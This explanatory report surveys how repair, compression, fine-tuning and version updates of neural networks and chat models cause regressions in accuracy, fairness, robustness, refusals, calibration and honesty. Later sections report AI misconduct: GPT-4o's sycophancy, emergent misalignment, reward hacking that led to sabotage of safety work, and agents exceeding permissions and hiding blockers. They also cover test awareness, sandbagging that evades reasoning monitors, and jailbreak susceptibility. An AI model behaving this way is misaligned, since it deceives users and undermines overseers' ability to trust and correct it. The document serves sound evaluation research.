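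*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a fairness measure a policy choice, because the harm from each kind of error differs between, say, emergency triage and routine screening. Even a measure that suits the decision can leave out its consequences. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that doctors use to estimate the risk of a urinary tract infection. Its developers revised it to be fairer between racial groups, and it improved on equal opportunity. The paper argues that patient outcomes matter at least as much, because a missed infection and an unnecessary test do different amounts of harm.

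The bank therefore has to decide what it owes applicants before it compares the two models. If its main duty is to lend to anyone who would repay, *Q* should be the approval rate among good borrowers, measured separately for each group. With τ at 2 points, the new model fails because group A's rate falls from 90% to 83%. If the bank chose the measure after seeing the table, it could pick the approval gap and claim that the update had made lending fairer.

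## Side effects of repairing and compressing a network

Engineers who repair or compress a network want most of its behaviour to stay the same. When they round off a model's weights, for example, they usually hope that users won't notice. Repair and compression are therefore a more demanding test of whether an update preserves behaviour than retraining on a year of new data, after which they expect many answers to change.

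### Repairing a model, a layer or a few neurons

Researchers call repair methods model-level, layer-level or neuron-level, depending on how much of the network they change.

*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) describes a model-level method that starts from test images the network gets wrong. It computes how much each neuron contributed to each wrong answer and groups images with similar patterns of contributions. In a network that estimates gaze direction, one group might contain eyes turned almost exactly to the border between two directions. Engineers look at a few images from each group to work out the cause, then collect new, unlabelled images. HUDD picks out the new images that resemble one of the groups, and the engineers label only those. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, adds the images to the original training data and retrains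 the network from its current weights.

The gaze network's 5,371 failing images fell into 16 groups, so an engineer who looks at five images per group has to look at only 80. Fahmy and colleagues keep the original training data when they retrain the network so that it doesn't lose accuracy elsewhere. But retraining can still change every weight, and it gives the difficult images more influence than before.

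*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) presents 3M-DNN, a method that looks for the smallest change to a network's weights that corrects a given set of mistakes. 3M-DNN splits the network at chosen layers and tries new values for the neurons at each split. For each part, a verification program (one that can prove statements about a network's outputs) finds a small change to a single layer that produces those values. 3M-DNN adds up the sizes of these changes, tries other values until its time runs out, and keeps the smallest repair it finds.

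One example is a tiny network with one input and two outputs. For an input of 1, the outputs are 11 and −11, so the network chooses class 1, but the right answer is class 2. Repairing it in a single layer requires changing a weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. Repairing it across two layers requires a total change of only 2.11. One weight changes from 0.01 to 0 and another from −1 to 1.1, and the outputs become 1 and 1.1.

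Refaeli and Katz prefer the smaller change because it should disturb other inputs less. But a small change to the weights can still have a large effect. In the example, a later layer multiplies the signal from the 0.01 weight by 1,000, so removing that weight removes most of the first output. The network's outputs also grow in proportion to its input, so both repairs switch the answer to class 2 for every positive input, including any for which class 1 was right. A larger network can more easily be repaired without changing many other answers, but the method still controls only the change to the weights and the results on the listed mistakes.

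Arachne, the neuron-level method mentioned earlier, limits itself further. In the version that Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, describe, it considers only the weights that feed the output layer. For each one, it computes how strongly the loss on the failing inputs depends on the weight and how much the weight contributes to the output. It keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both counts. It then creates many candidate sets of new values for these weights and repeatedly moves each candidate towards the best ones found so far, using this score:

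score = (failures corrected + 1) ÷ (loss on failures + 1) + (correct answers kept + 1) ÷ (loss on those inputs + 1)

Arachne removed 27.5% of the most common type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier without additional training data, and disturbed other answers less than retraining did. The second half of its score for repairs discourages breaking correct answers, but only on a fixed sample of inputs, and the formula has no term for attacks or groups of people.

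### Sixteen repair methods compared

The best evidence on side effects comes from a study by You and colleagues, who ran 16 repair methods (six model-level, two layer-level and eight neuron-level) on five image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), UTKFace (faces), CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 with both coloured and uncoloured pictures. They used a separate network for each collection, from 8 to 249 layers deep. They kept the repair images apart from the test images and repeated each experiment three times.

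No method did best on every measure. Out of 63 cases, only 11 repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used model-level methods. (The study's formula for the repair rate divides by all test images, but the published rates make sense only as shares of the original errors. One method scored over 70% on MNIST, where the network had got only 2.1% of the images wrong.) The averages for each level were:

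| Level of repair | Relative change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Editing a few neurons lowered accuracy the most and broke almost as many correct answers as retraining the whole network. Layer-level methods broke the fewest correct answers but also repaired the fewest errors. One of the two layer-level methods was tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so its average leaves out the harder datasets. GenMuNN, a neuron-level method, broke no correct answers, but on four of the five datasets it repaired no errors.

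The clearest regression came from HUDD on CIFAR10S. Accuracy rose from 65.54% to 68.82%, but the attack success rate rose by a relative 8.65% and the fairness gap widened from 0.319 to 0.341. This gap is the average of the differences between groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. HUDD also caused negative flips on 6.59% of the images, so on a test set of 10,000 it made 659 correct predictions wrong and corrected about 987 wrong ones.

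Higher accuracy alone can't explain the rise in attack success rates on CIFAR10S. It can raise the rate when the rate is the share of all images on which an attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, but these rates were mostly around 80%, which is more than the share of images the network got right. They must therefore be either the share of correct answers that attacks broke or the share of all images that the network got wrong under attack. Robust accuracy fell under either definition.

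HUDD reduced robustness on all five datasets. You et al. suggest that HUDD fits the small number of failing images too closely, but they did not test this explanation. The fairness result needs careful interpretation because the two groups in CIFAR10S are colour and greyscale pictures of objects. On UTKFace, whose groups are defined by race, HUDD narrowed the gap by about a quarter.

You et al. single out 3M-DNN for the worst loss of fairness, a 44% increase in the gap on UTKFace. That gap was small to begin with, and rose from 0.0202 to 0.0291, or from about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. HUDD's loss on CIFAR10S was more than twice as large in points but only 7% in relative terms, because the gap there was already wide. The UTKFace test set has 1,976 faces. If they were divided evenly by race and correct label, different answers on about nine faces could produce the whole increase, so the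 44% figure is weak evidence that layer-level repair is especially unfair. 3M-DNN also lowered accuracy on UTKFace, so the usual accuracy test would have given some warning.

### Repairs that improved another property

Some repairs also improved properties they weren't designed to improve. Apricot, a model-level method, trains about 20 copies of a network on different parts of the training data. It then moves the original weights towards those of copies that get a failing input right and away from those of copies that get it wrong. On MNIST, this raised accuracy by about 1.2% in relative terms and cut the attack success rate by about 70%, to 23%, with negative flips on only 0.39% of images. On UTKFace, it narrowed the fairness gap by 31%. But Apricot took almost 14 hours on MNIST, compared with about a minute for HUDD, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10%.

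INNER, a neuron-level method, had the best fairness results. It reduced the gap from 0.020 to 0.013 on UTKFace and from 0.319 to 0.293 on CIFAR10S. But it also caused negative flips on 9.6% of the CIFAR10S images, and on MNIST it raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 99.7%. These results suggest that a method's effect on one property or dataset is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

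Repair can also target fairness directly. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) presents a method that looks for the neurons with the most influence on an unwanted behaviour and changes no more than 10% of the network's neurons. When aimed at unequal treatment, the method reduced measured unfairness by 61.9% on average while keeping accuracy high. The repairs that You and colleagues tested counted only wrong answers as faults, so the search did not guard against losses of robustness or fairness that left answers correct. You and colleagues reduced such losses after a repair by combining the outputs of the old and repaired models.

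The comparison covers only image classifiers, and most methods worked less well on larger networks. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the same methods would affect a large language model.

### Rare inputs after pruning

Compression has a different goal from repair, but it can do similar damage. Suppose a developer has to delete one of two neurons. Deleting neuron A would break 2% of the answers on common images, which make up 99% of the test set, and so lower average accuracy by about two points. Deleting neuron B would break half the answers on a rare kind of image, which makes up the other 1%, but lower average accuracy by only half a point. A method that protects average accuracy therefore deletes neuron B. Developers usually train a pruned network a little longer, and a gain of half a point on the common images is enough to restore the average even if accuracy on the rare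 ones doesn't recover.

Quantization can favour common inputs in the same way. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods for language models, use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Types of text missing from the sample have less influence on the rounding.

An early study of pruning, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), described a way to find the images that pruning affects. A single pruned network might disagree with a single original only because their random seeds differed, so the study compared a population of pruned networks with a population of unpruned ones. For each image, it took the most common answer from each population, then selected the images where the two answers differed. These differences are much more likely to come from the pruning. The method does not need correct labels, so a team can also use it on new, unlabelled images, although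 it then shows only where the answers changed, not whether they got worse.

### Changed answers in quantized language models

Rounding changes every weight a little, which slightly shifts the probability a model gives to each possible answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that an answer is most likely to change when the probabilities of the model's top two choices are close. The gap tends to be wider for correct answers, so they change less often than wrong ones. But when a wrong answer changes, it often becomes another wrong answer.

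These tendencies can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Rounding changes 3% of the right answers, so 15 become wrong. It also changes 9% of the wrong answers, or 45, and about a third of these become right. Accuracy stays at 50%. The study found that roughly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The total number of changes depended heavily on the task. In some quantized versions, 12% to 30% of answers to multi-step maths problems switched between right and wrong, compared with 2% to 4% on a trivia test.

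Compressing a language model often changes which questions it answers correctly, even when its accuracy stays the same. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published single-task comparisons between a compressed model and its original, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right.

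About half of such changes are improvements, and lucky guesses account for some of the rest. The total shift in a model's output probabilities also limits how many answers can change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered versions of models and found that this limit was several times higher than the number of answers that compression changed.

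Two compressed versions of the same model can also have similar accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Singh used GPTQ and AWQ to make 4-bit versions of one seven-billion-weight model and tested them on 1,000 maths problems. Their average accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%. Replacing the GPTQ version with the AWQ version would change 9.12% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different sample of text for the rounding could change which method scored higher. A company that quantizes the same model again with a new sample has therefore made an update, even if the method and file size stay the same.

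Developers rarely state how much change they would accept. Singh examined 16 public claims, from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None used a numerical tolerance set in advance, and none came with the models' individual answers, which a reader would need to check the claim. Singh concludes that the published evidence can't establish the claims, not that they are false.

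### Stereotypes and unequal treatment

Bias in language models is harder to measure than a wrong answer, and the results depend on the test. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models of about 8 or 14 billion weights, each in seven quantized versions. One of their tests, BBQ, includes questions that the text does not give enough information to answer, so that the right response is to admit this. The bias score measures how far a model's answers lean towards a stereotype instead, with zero as the best score. The following figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

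| Version | MMLU accuracy | BBQ bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 3.8 |
| 8-bit AWQ | 62.0% | 5.7 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 64.8% | 7.0 |
| 3-bit AWQ | 42.6% | 13.0 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights | 47.5% | 2.3 |

The 4-bit AWQ version is a clear non-functional regression because its accuracy rose while its bias score nearly doubled. The 3-bit version would have failed an accuracy test. SmoothQuant, another rounding method, reduced the bias score but also cut accuracy by a quarter, so the resulting model is not a safer choice.

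Other models in the study degraded much less. With 4-bit AWQ, the bias score of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 2.2 to 1.6. The 8-bit versions of the other three models showed no significant change in this score. Across all 13 benchmarks, quantization made the models' language less toxic and hardly affected its sentiment, but it tended to slightly increase stereotypes and unfair decisions in generated text.

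Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that quantization usually affected groups defined by gender, race and religion to a similar degree, except on tests where the model wrote out a decision about a person. This is some evidence that compression does not always harm the smallest groups most. But they ran each model only once per test, and tests of stereotypes don't measure, for example, how well a model serves people who write in an uncommon dialect.

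Distillation and pruning can reduce bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which distilled models became steadily less toxic, or less biased but also less capable, and another in which removing whole parts of a network tended to reduce bias. Distilled models are still worth testing, because a student learns to match its teacher on the inputs used for distillation. If those inputs include few examples of some kind, little in the training forces the two models to agree on such examples.

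### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether models still refuse after compression, using 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points while text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original. The largest drop was in a Llama model with about a billion weights, compressed with GPTQ. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5. All nine cases remained after a second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers.

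Quality here means how closely the text resembles a reference answer, not how accurate it is. The losses also depended on the method, with seven of the nine cases occurring among the 11 GPTQ and AWQ versions. In GGUF, a file format popular on personal computers, versions with five to eight bits changed the refusal rate by less than three points. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also found more deception and more compliance with harmful requests in a 4-bit model that still followed ordinary instructions well.

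Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or even improved trustworthiness. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found shifts in both directions among three models with three to four billion weights. At eight bits, none changed significantly. At four bits, one model produced harmful text more often in one type of test, while another, Llama-3.2-3B, went from complying with 45.0% of prompts written to get around its safety training to 34.8%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising danger.

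Kadadekar had found the opposite for a Llama model of the same version and size, whose refusal rate fell by 21 to 23 points under GPTQ and AWQ. The two studies used different prompts and different quantization software, and Kaya's experiments suggest that the software matters. When Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors to the weights, the models' compliance rates hardly changed on average. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the shift in compliance, and halving them reduced Llama's drop from 10.3 points to 5.8. The shift therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding errors as well as their size. Two files of the same model at the same number of bits can have different patterns, so a safety test of one is weak evidence about the other.

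## Changes in safety and honesty when language models are updated

Ordinary updates meant to improve a chat model can, like compression, change how often it refuses dangerous requests. An accuracy test is less useful for a chat model than for an image classifier because most requests have no single right answer, so developers judge a new version mainly by capability benchmarks and preference tests. A capability benchmark is a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions or coding tasks. In a preference test, people choose between answers from two versions. A similar method, the A/B test, gives a small share of live users the new version and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. For chat models, the benchmark score or preference rate replaces *A* in the definition of a non-functional regression.

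A benchmark score depends on how the developer runs the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, gave the highest score the model reached at any effort setting. Suppose an old model scores 70% at low effort and 80% at high effort, and its replacement scores 66% and 82%. The published score rises by two points, but users of the low setting get a model that scores four points lower. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model) did not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

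A maths benchmark contains no dangerous requests, so it cannot show whether an updated model refuses fewer of them. Preference tests can reward flattery, because people often like to hear that they are right. Most benchmarks don't measure confidence, so they miss changes in calibration. Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, also have to report honestly on their work, but a coding benchmark usually checks only whether the finished program runs correctly, not whether the agent told the user that it had skipped part of the job. These properties need separate tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for hallucinations (invented facts), obedience to restrictions, deception in coding tasks and honesty when the model's search tool is broken.

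### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in most of its tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

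OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it fine-tuned a model on ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

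The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. The reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

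| Weight on user feedback | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before the update) | 7.60 | 6.30 |
| 25% (either change alone) | 7.00 | 6.75 |
| 40% (both changes) | 6.40 | 7.20 |

If two changes each add 15 points to the weight on feedback, the frank answer still wins when a team tests them separately, but the flattering answer wins when the team combines them.

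The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including most of the tests of behaviour. The small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests mainly to follow overall progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

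The only warning came from the experts who talk to each new model before release, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against positive measured results. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

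The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, but bad advice may do harm weeks later. The A/B test had the same weakness because it counted thumbs-up ratings. The new training had also used these ratings as a reward, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour that the training had encouraged.

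OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be slight, but said it would now announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

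Almost everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post gives sycophancy scores for the two versions, so the size of the regression is unknown. It could have affected a very large number of people, since 500 million were using ChatGPT each week. The general mechanism has independent support from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes rate a well-written answer that agrees with the user above a correct one.

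### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies that adapt a chat model to their own work can weaken its refusals even when their data contains nothing dangerous. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. After fine-tuning on one of these collections, the share of responses in the most harmful category rose from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from about 5% to just over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

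A later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), offers an explanation. It showed that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answers. An answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, even in a model without safety training. The ordinary examples used in fine-tuning nearly always begin by helping, and training on them changes the opening tokens most, where the refusal behaviour was concentrated.

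The size of the loss depends on the training settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found more damage with high learning rates and small batches. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing such settings better, without making the models less useful, so much of the loss was avoidable. But a company that chooses settings by the score on its own task has no reason to pick the safer ones, because safer and less safe settings score about the same.

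The loss of safety is also harder to measure than the early figures suggest. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated safety tests after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up and found surprisingly large differences between the results. As with a change of random seed, a safe result for one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence that the next will be safe. These studies show that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe, but they used openly available or older models, so their rates are a poor estimate for a leading model of 2026.

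### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned. Some praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, for example, and others gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

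In one control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security class. Training on this data did not produce the broad change, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and nearly all were coherent, which suggests that the training had not simply broken the models. Betley and colleagues published a fuller version of their study in *Nature* in 2026 and reported misalignment rates of about 50% for GPT-4.1, which is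 newer than GPT-4o.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models, however. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, trained nine openly available models on the insecure code, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to only 0.68%. That is a tenfold increase, but a release test with 100 questions would more likely than not miss it. The effect can also be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced it to patterns inside the network associated with badly behaved characters, and found that a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour.

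All these experiments used data chosen for its faults, which a team making an ordinary update would try to avoid. The most relevant evidence for ordinary updates comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real coding tasks whose automatic checks it could pass without solving the problem. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere and sometimes sabotaged AI safety work. The researchers had first given the model documents describing such cheats, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen by accident.

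The model then received standard safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent. A team that tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

### Calibration after preference training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows an unusually clear regression in calibration with almost no change in exam scores. OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after the stage of training that taught it to give answers people prefer. The average score on a set of exams was 73.7% before this stage and 74.0% after it. OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by grouping answers by the model's confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. This average, called the expected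 calibration error, rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from less than one percentage point to more than seven.

A language model is first trained to predict text, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the text that comes next. If the evidence in a question points to answer A 70% of the time and to answer B 30% of the time, the model minimizes its loss by giving them probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the model is then rewarded for correct answers, its best strategy is to always choose A, which is right 70% of the time. Choosing A and B in proportion to their probabilities is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. An accuracy test that takes the model's most likely answer gives 70% both before and after this change.

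Much of the lost information may still be recoverable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that flattening all of a similarly trained model's probabilities by one fixed amount made it fairly well calibrated again. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence several chat models stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Neither finding helps users who see only an answer, without a confidence estimate.

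The usual benchmarks can make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks give no marks for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 marks more on average than an honest "I don't know". If a new version makes such guesses on 100 questions that the old version declined to answer, its score rises by about 20 marks, but its users receive about 80 more false statements.

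### Comparisons in recent system cards

Developers often run the old and new versions of a current model on the same tests and report the results in a system card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, and warns that figures for the older models may differ slightly from those at their launch because OpenAI tested the latest version of each. GPT-5.2 did as well or better on most tests of prohibited content. It improved especially on conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, where GPT-5.1 had scored lower. OpenAI also ran an automatic monitor over a large sample of real conversations and found deception in 1.6% of those with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, which was significantly less than with GPT-5.1.

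Larger improvements followed in September 2026. OpenAI built a test from an incident in which its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. Both results matter because a model could refuse every harmful request by refusing all requests.

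A model that passes all 100 independent cases in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

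In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that Jain described the first two of these qualities as a trade-off. An agent can be lazy by giving up whenever it meets a locked folder, or exceed its authority by getting around the lock. Training that rewards persistence can easily encourage an agent to break rules as well as finish the task. Dishonest reporting is harder to defend as a side effect of persistence, since an agent can work hard and still admit what it did. In April 2025, good results from users had outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time OpenAI withheld the model because of its conduct, although it had improved in other ways.

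OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

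Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from five shops, but the file for one shop is missing. An agent that returns the total for the other four and mentions the missing file has still done a useful job. If the agent does not mention it, the manager has no reason to check the total and may order too little stock. The total is the same in both cases, so a test that checks only the total would score both agents the same.

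Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the regression is smaller there than in the model itself. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 may have to write similar instructions.

OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews system cards, judges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this partly mitigated the loss. He is less reassured by the unchanged scores, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

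This could distort a comparison even if both versions take the same test. Suppose two models break the rules in 10% of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. The old one recognises half of all tests and the new one 80%. Their measured rates of rule-breaking are 5% and 2%, which looks like a large improvement, although users would notice no difference. Nobody has shown that this explains the GPT-6.2 results, but the possibility makes similar or slightly better scores weak evidence that conduct has stayed the same. The comparisons also all come from one company testing its own models, so they can't show how common such regressions are among other developers.

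### Real regressions and scoring errors

Sometimes a reported regression comes from how the model was tested. The best-known dispute is over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and the share of its coding answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse and took these figures as proof.

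Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the first test was prime. They argued that both versions were mostly guessing, with the March version usually answering that a number was prime and the June version usually answering that it was not. On a list of primes, that change alone would lower accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero, with no loss of mathematical ability.

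Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that guessed, or nearly always gave the same answer, would score about 50%, which fits the June result but not the March one. The criticism was right about the original test and explains much of the fall reported there, but a drop of 33 points remained. Chen and colleagues link this drop to another change in the June version, which often ignored the instruction to reason step by step.

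The coding result was more clearly due to the scoring. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which look tidy in a chat window but stop the text from running as a program. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved about 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. An update can change behaviour greatly without changing capability, so the study did not show that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. But for a developer whose software ran the model's answers directly, the failure rate had still risen from 48% to 90%. Whether the formatting change is a regression depends on whether *Q* measures the quality of the code or the share of answers that the software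 can use.

Similar problems still occur. GPT-5.2 Instant, which answers without a long stage of reasoning, scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a jailbreak test. OpenAI examined the failures and found that the automatic grader had marked some of them wrongly, but the rest appeared to be a real regression in requests about illicit activity. GPT-5.2 Thinking also seemed more likely to invent answers to questions about images that the testers had removed. This was partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, which left the model no permitted way to report that the image was missing. However, a user who asks for a single number from a file that failed to upload would still get an invented one.

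A comparison that OpenAI published in April 2026, four months after releasing GPT-5.2, includes one doubtful regression and one convincing one. It measured how well a second model, the monitor, could detect certain behaviour by reading GPT-5.2's written reasoning. Detection was somewhat worse than for GPT-5 overall, and substantially worse in two groups of tests. In one group, the testers planted a hint in the tested model's memory, and the monitor seemed to raise more false alarms about the hint being used. OpenAI read the cases and found that in many of them the reasoning did refer to the hint and apparently used it. The grader had counted these alarms as false because the hint had no visible effect on the final answer, so much of this regression may be a fault of the test.

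The other group concerned sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could. The monitor missed more cases in this group, and the ones that OpenAI inspected appeared to be genuine. In one example, the model's reasoning clearly rejected a hint, but the model was still more likely to choose a wrong answer.

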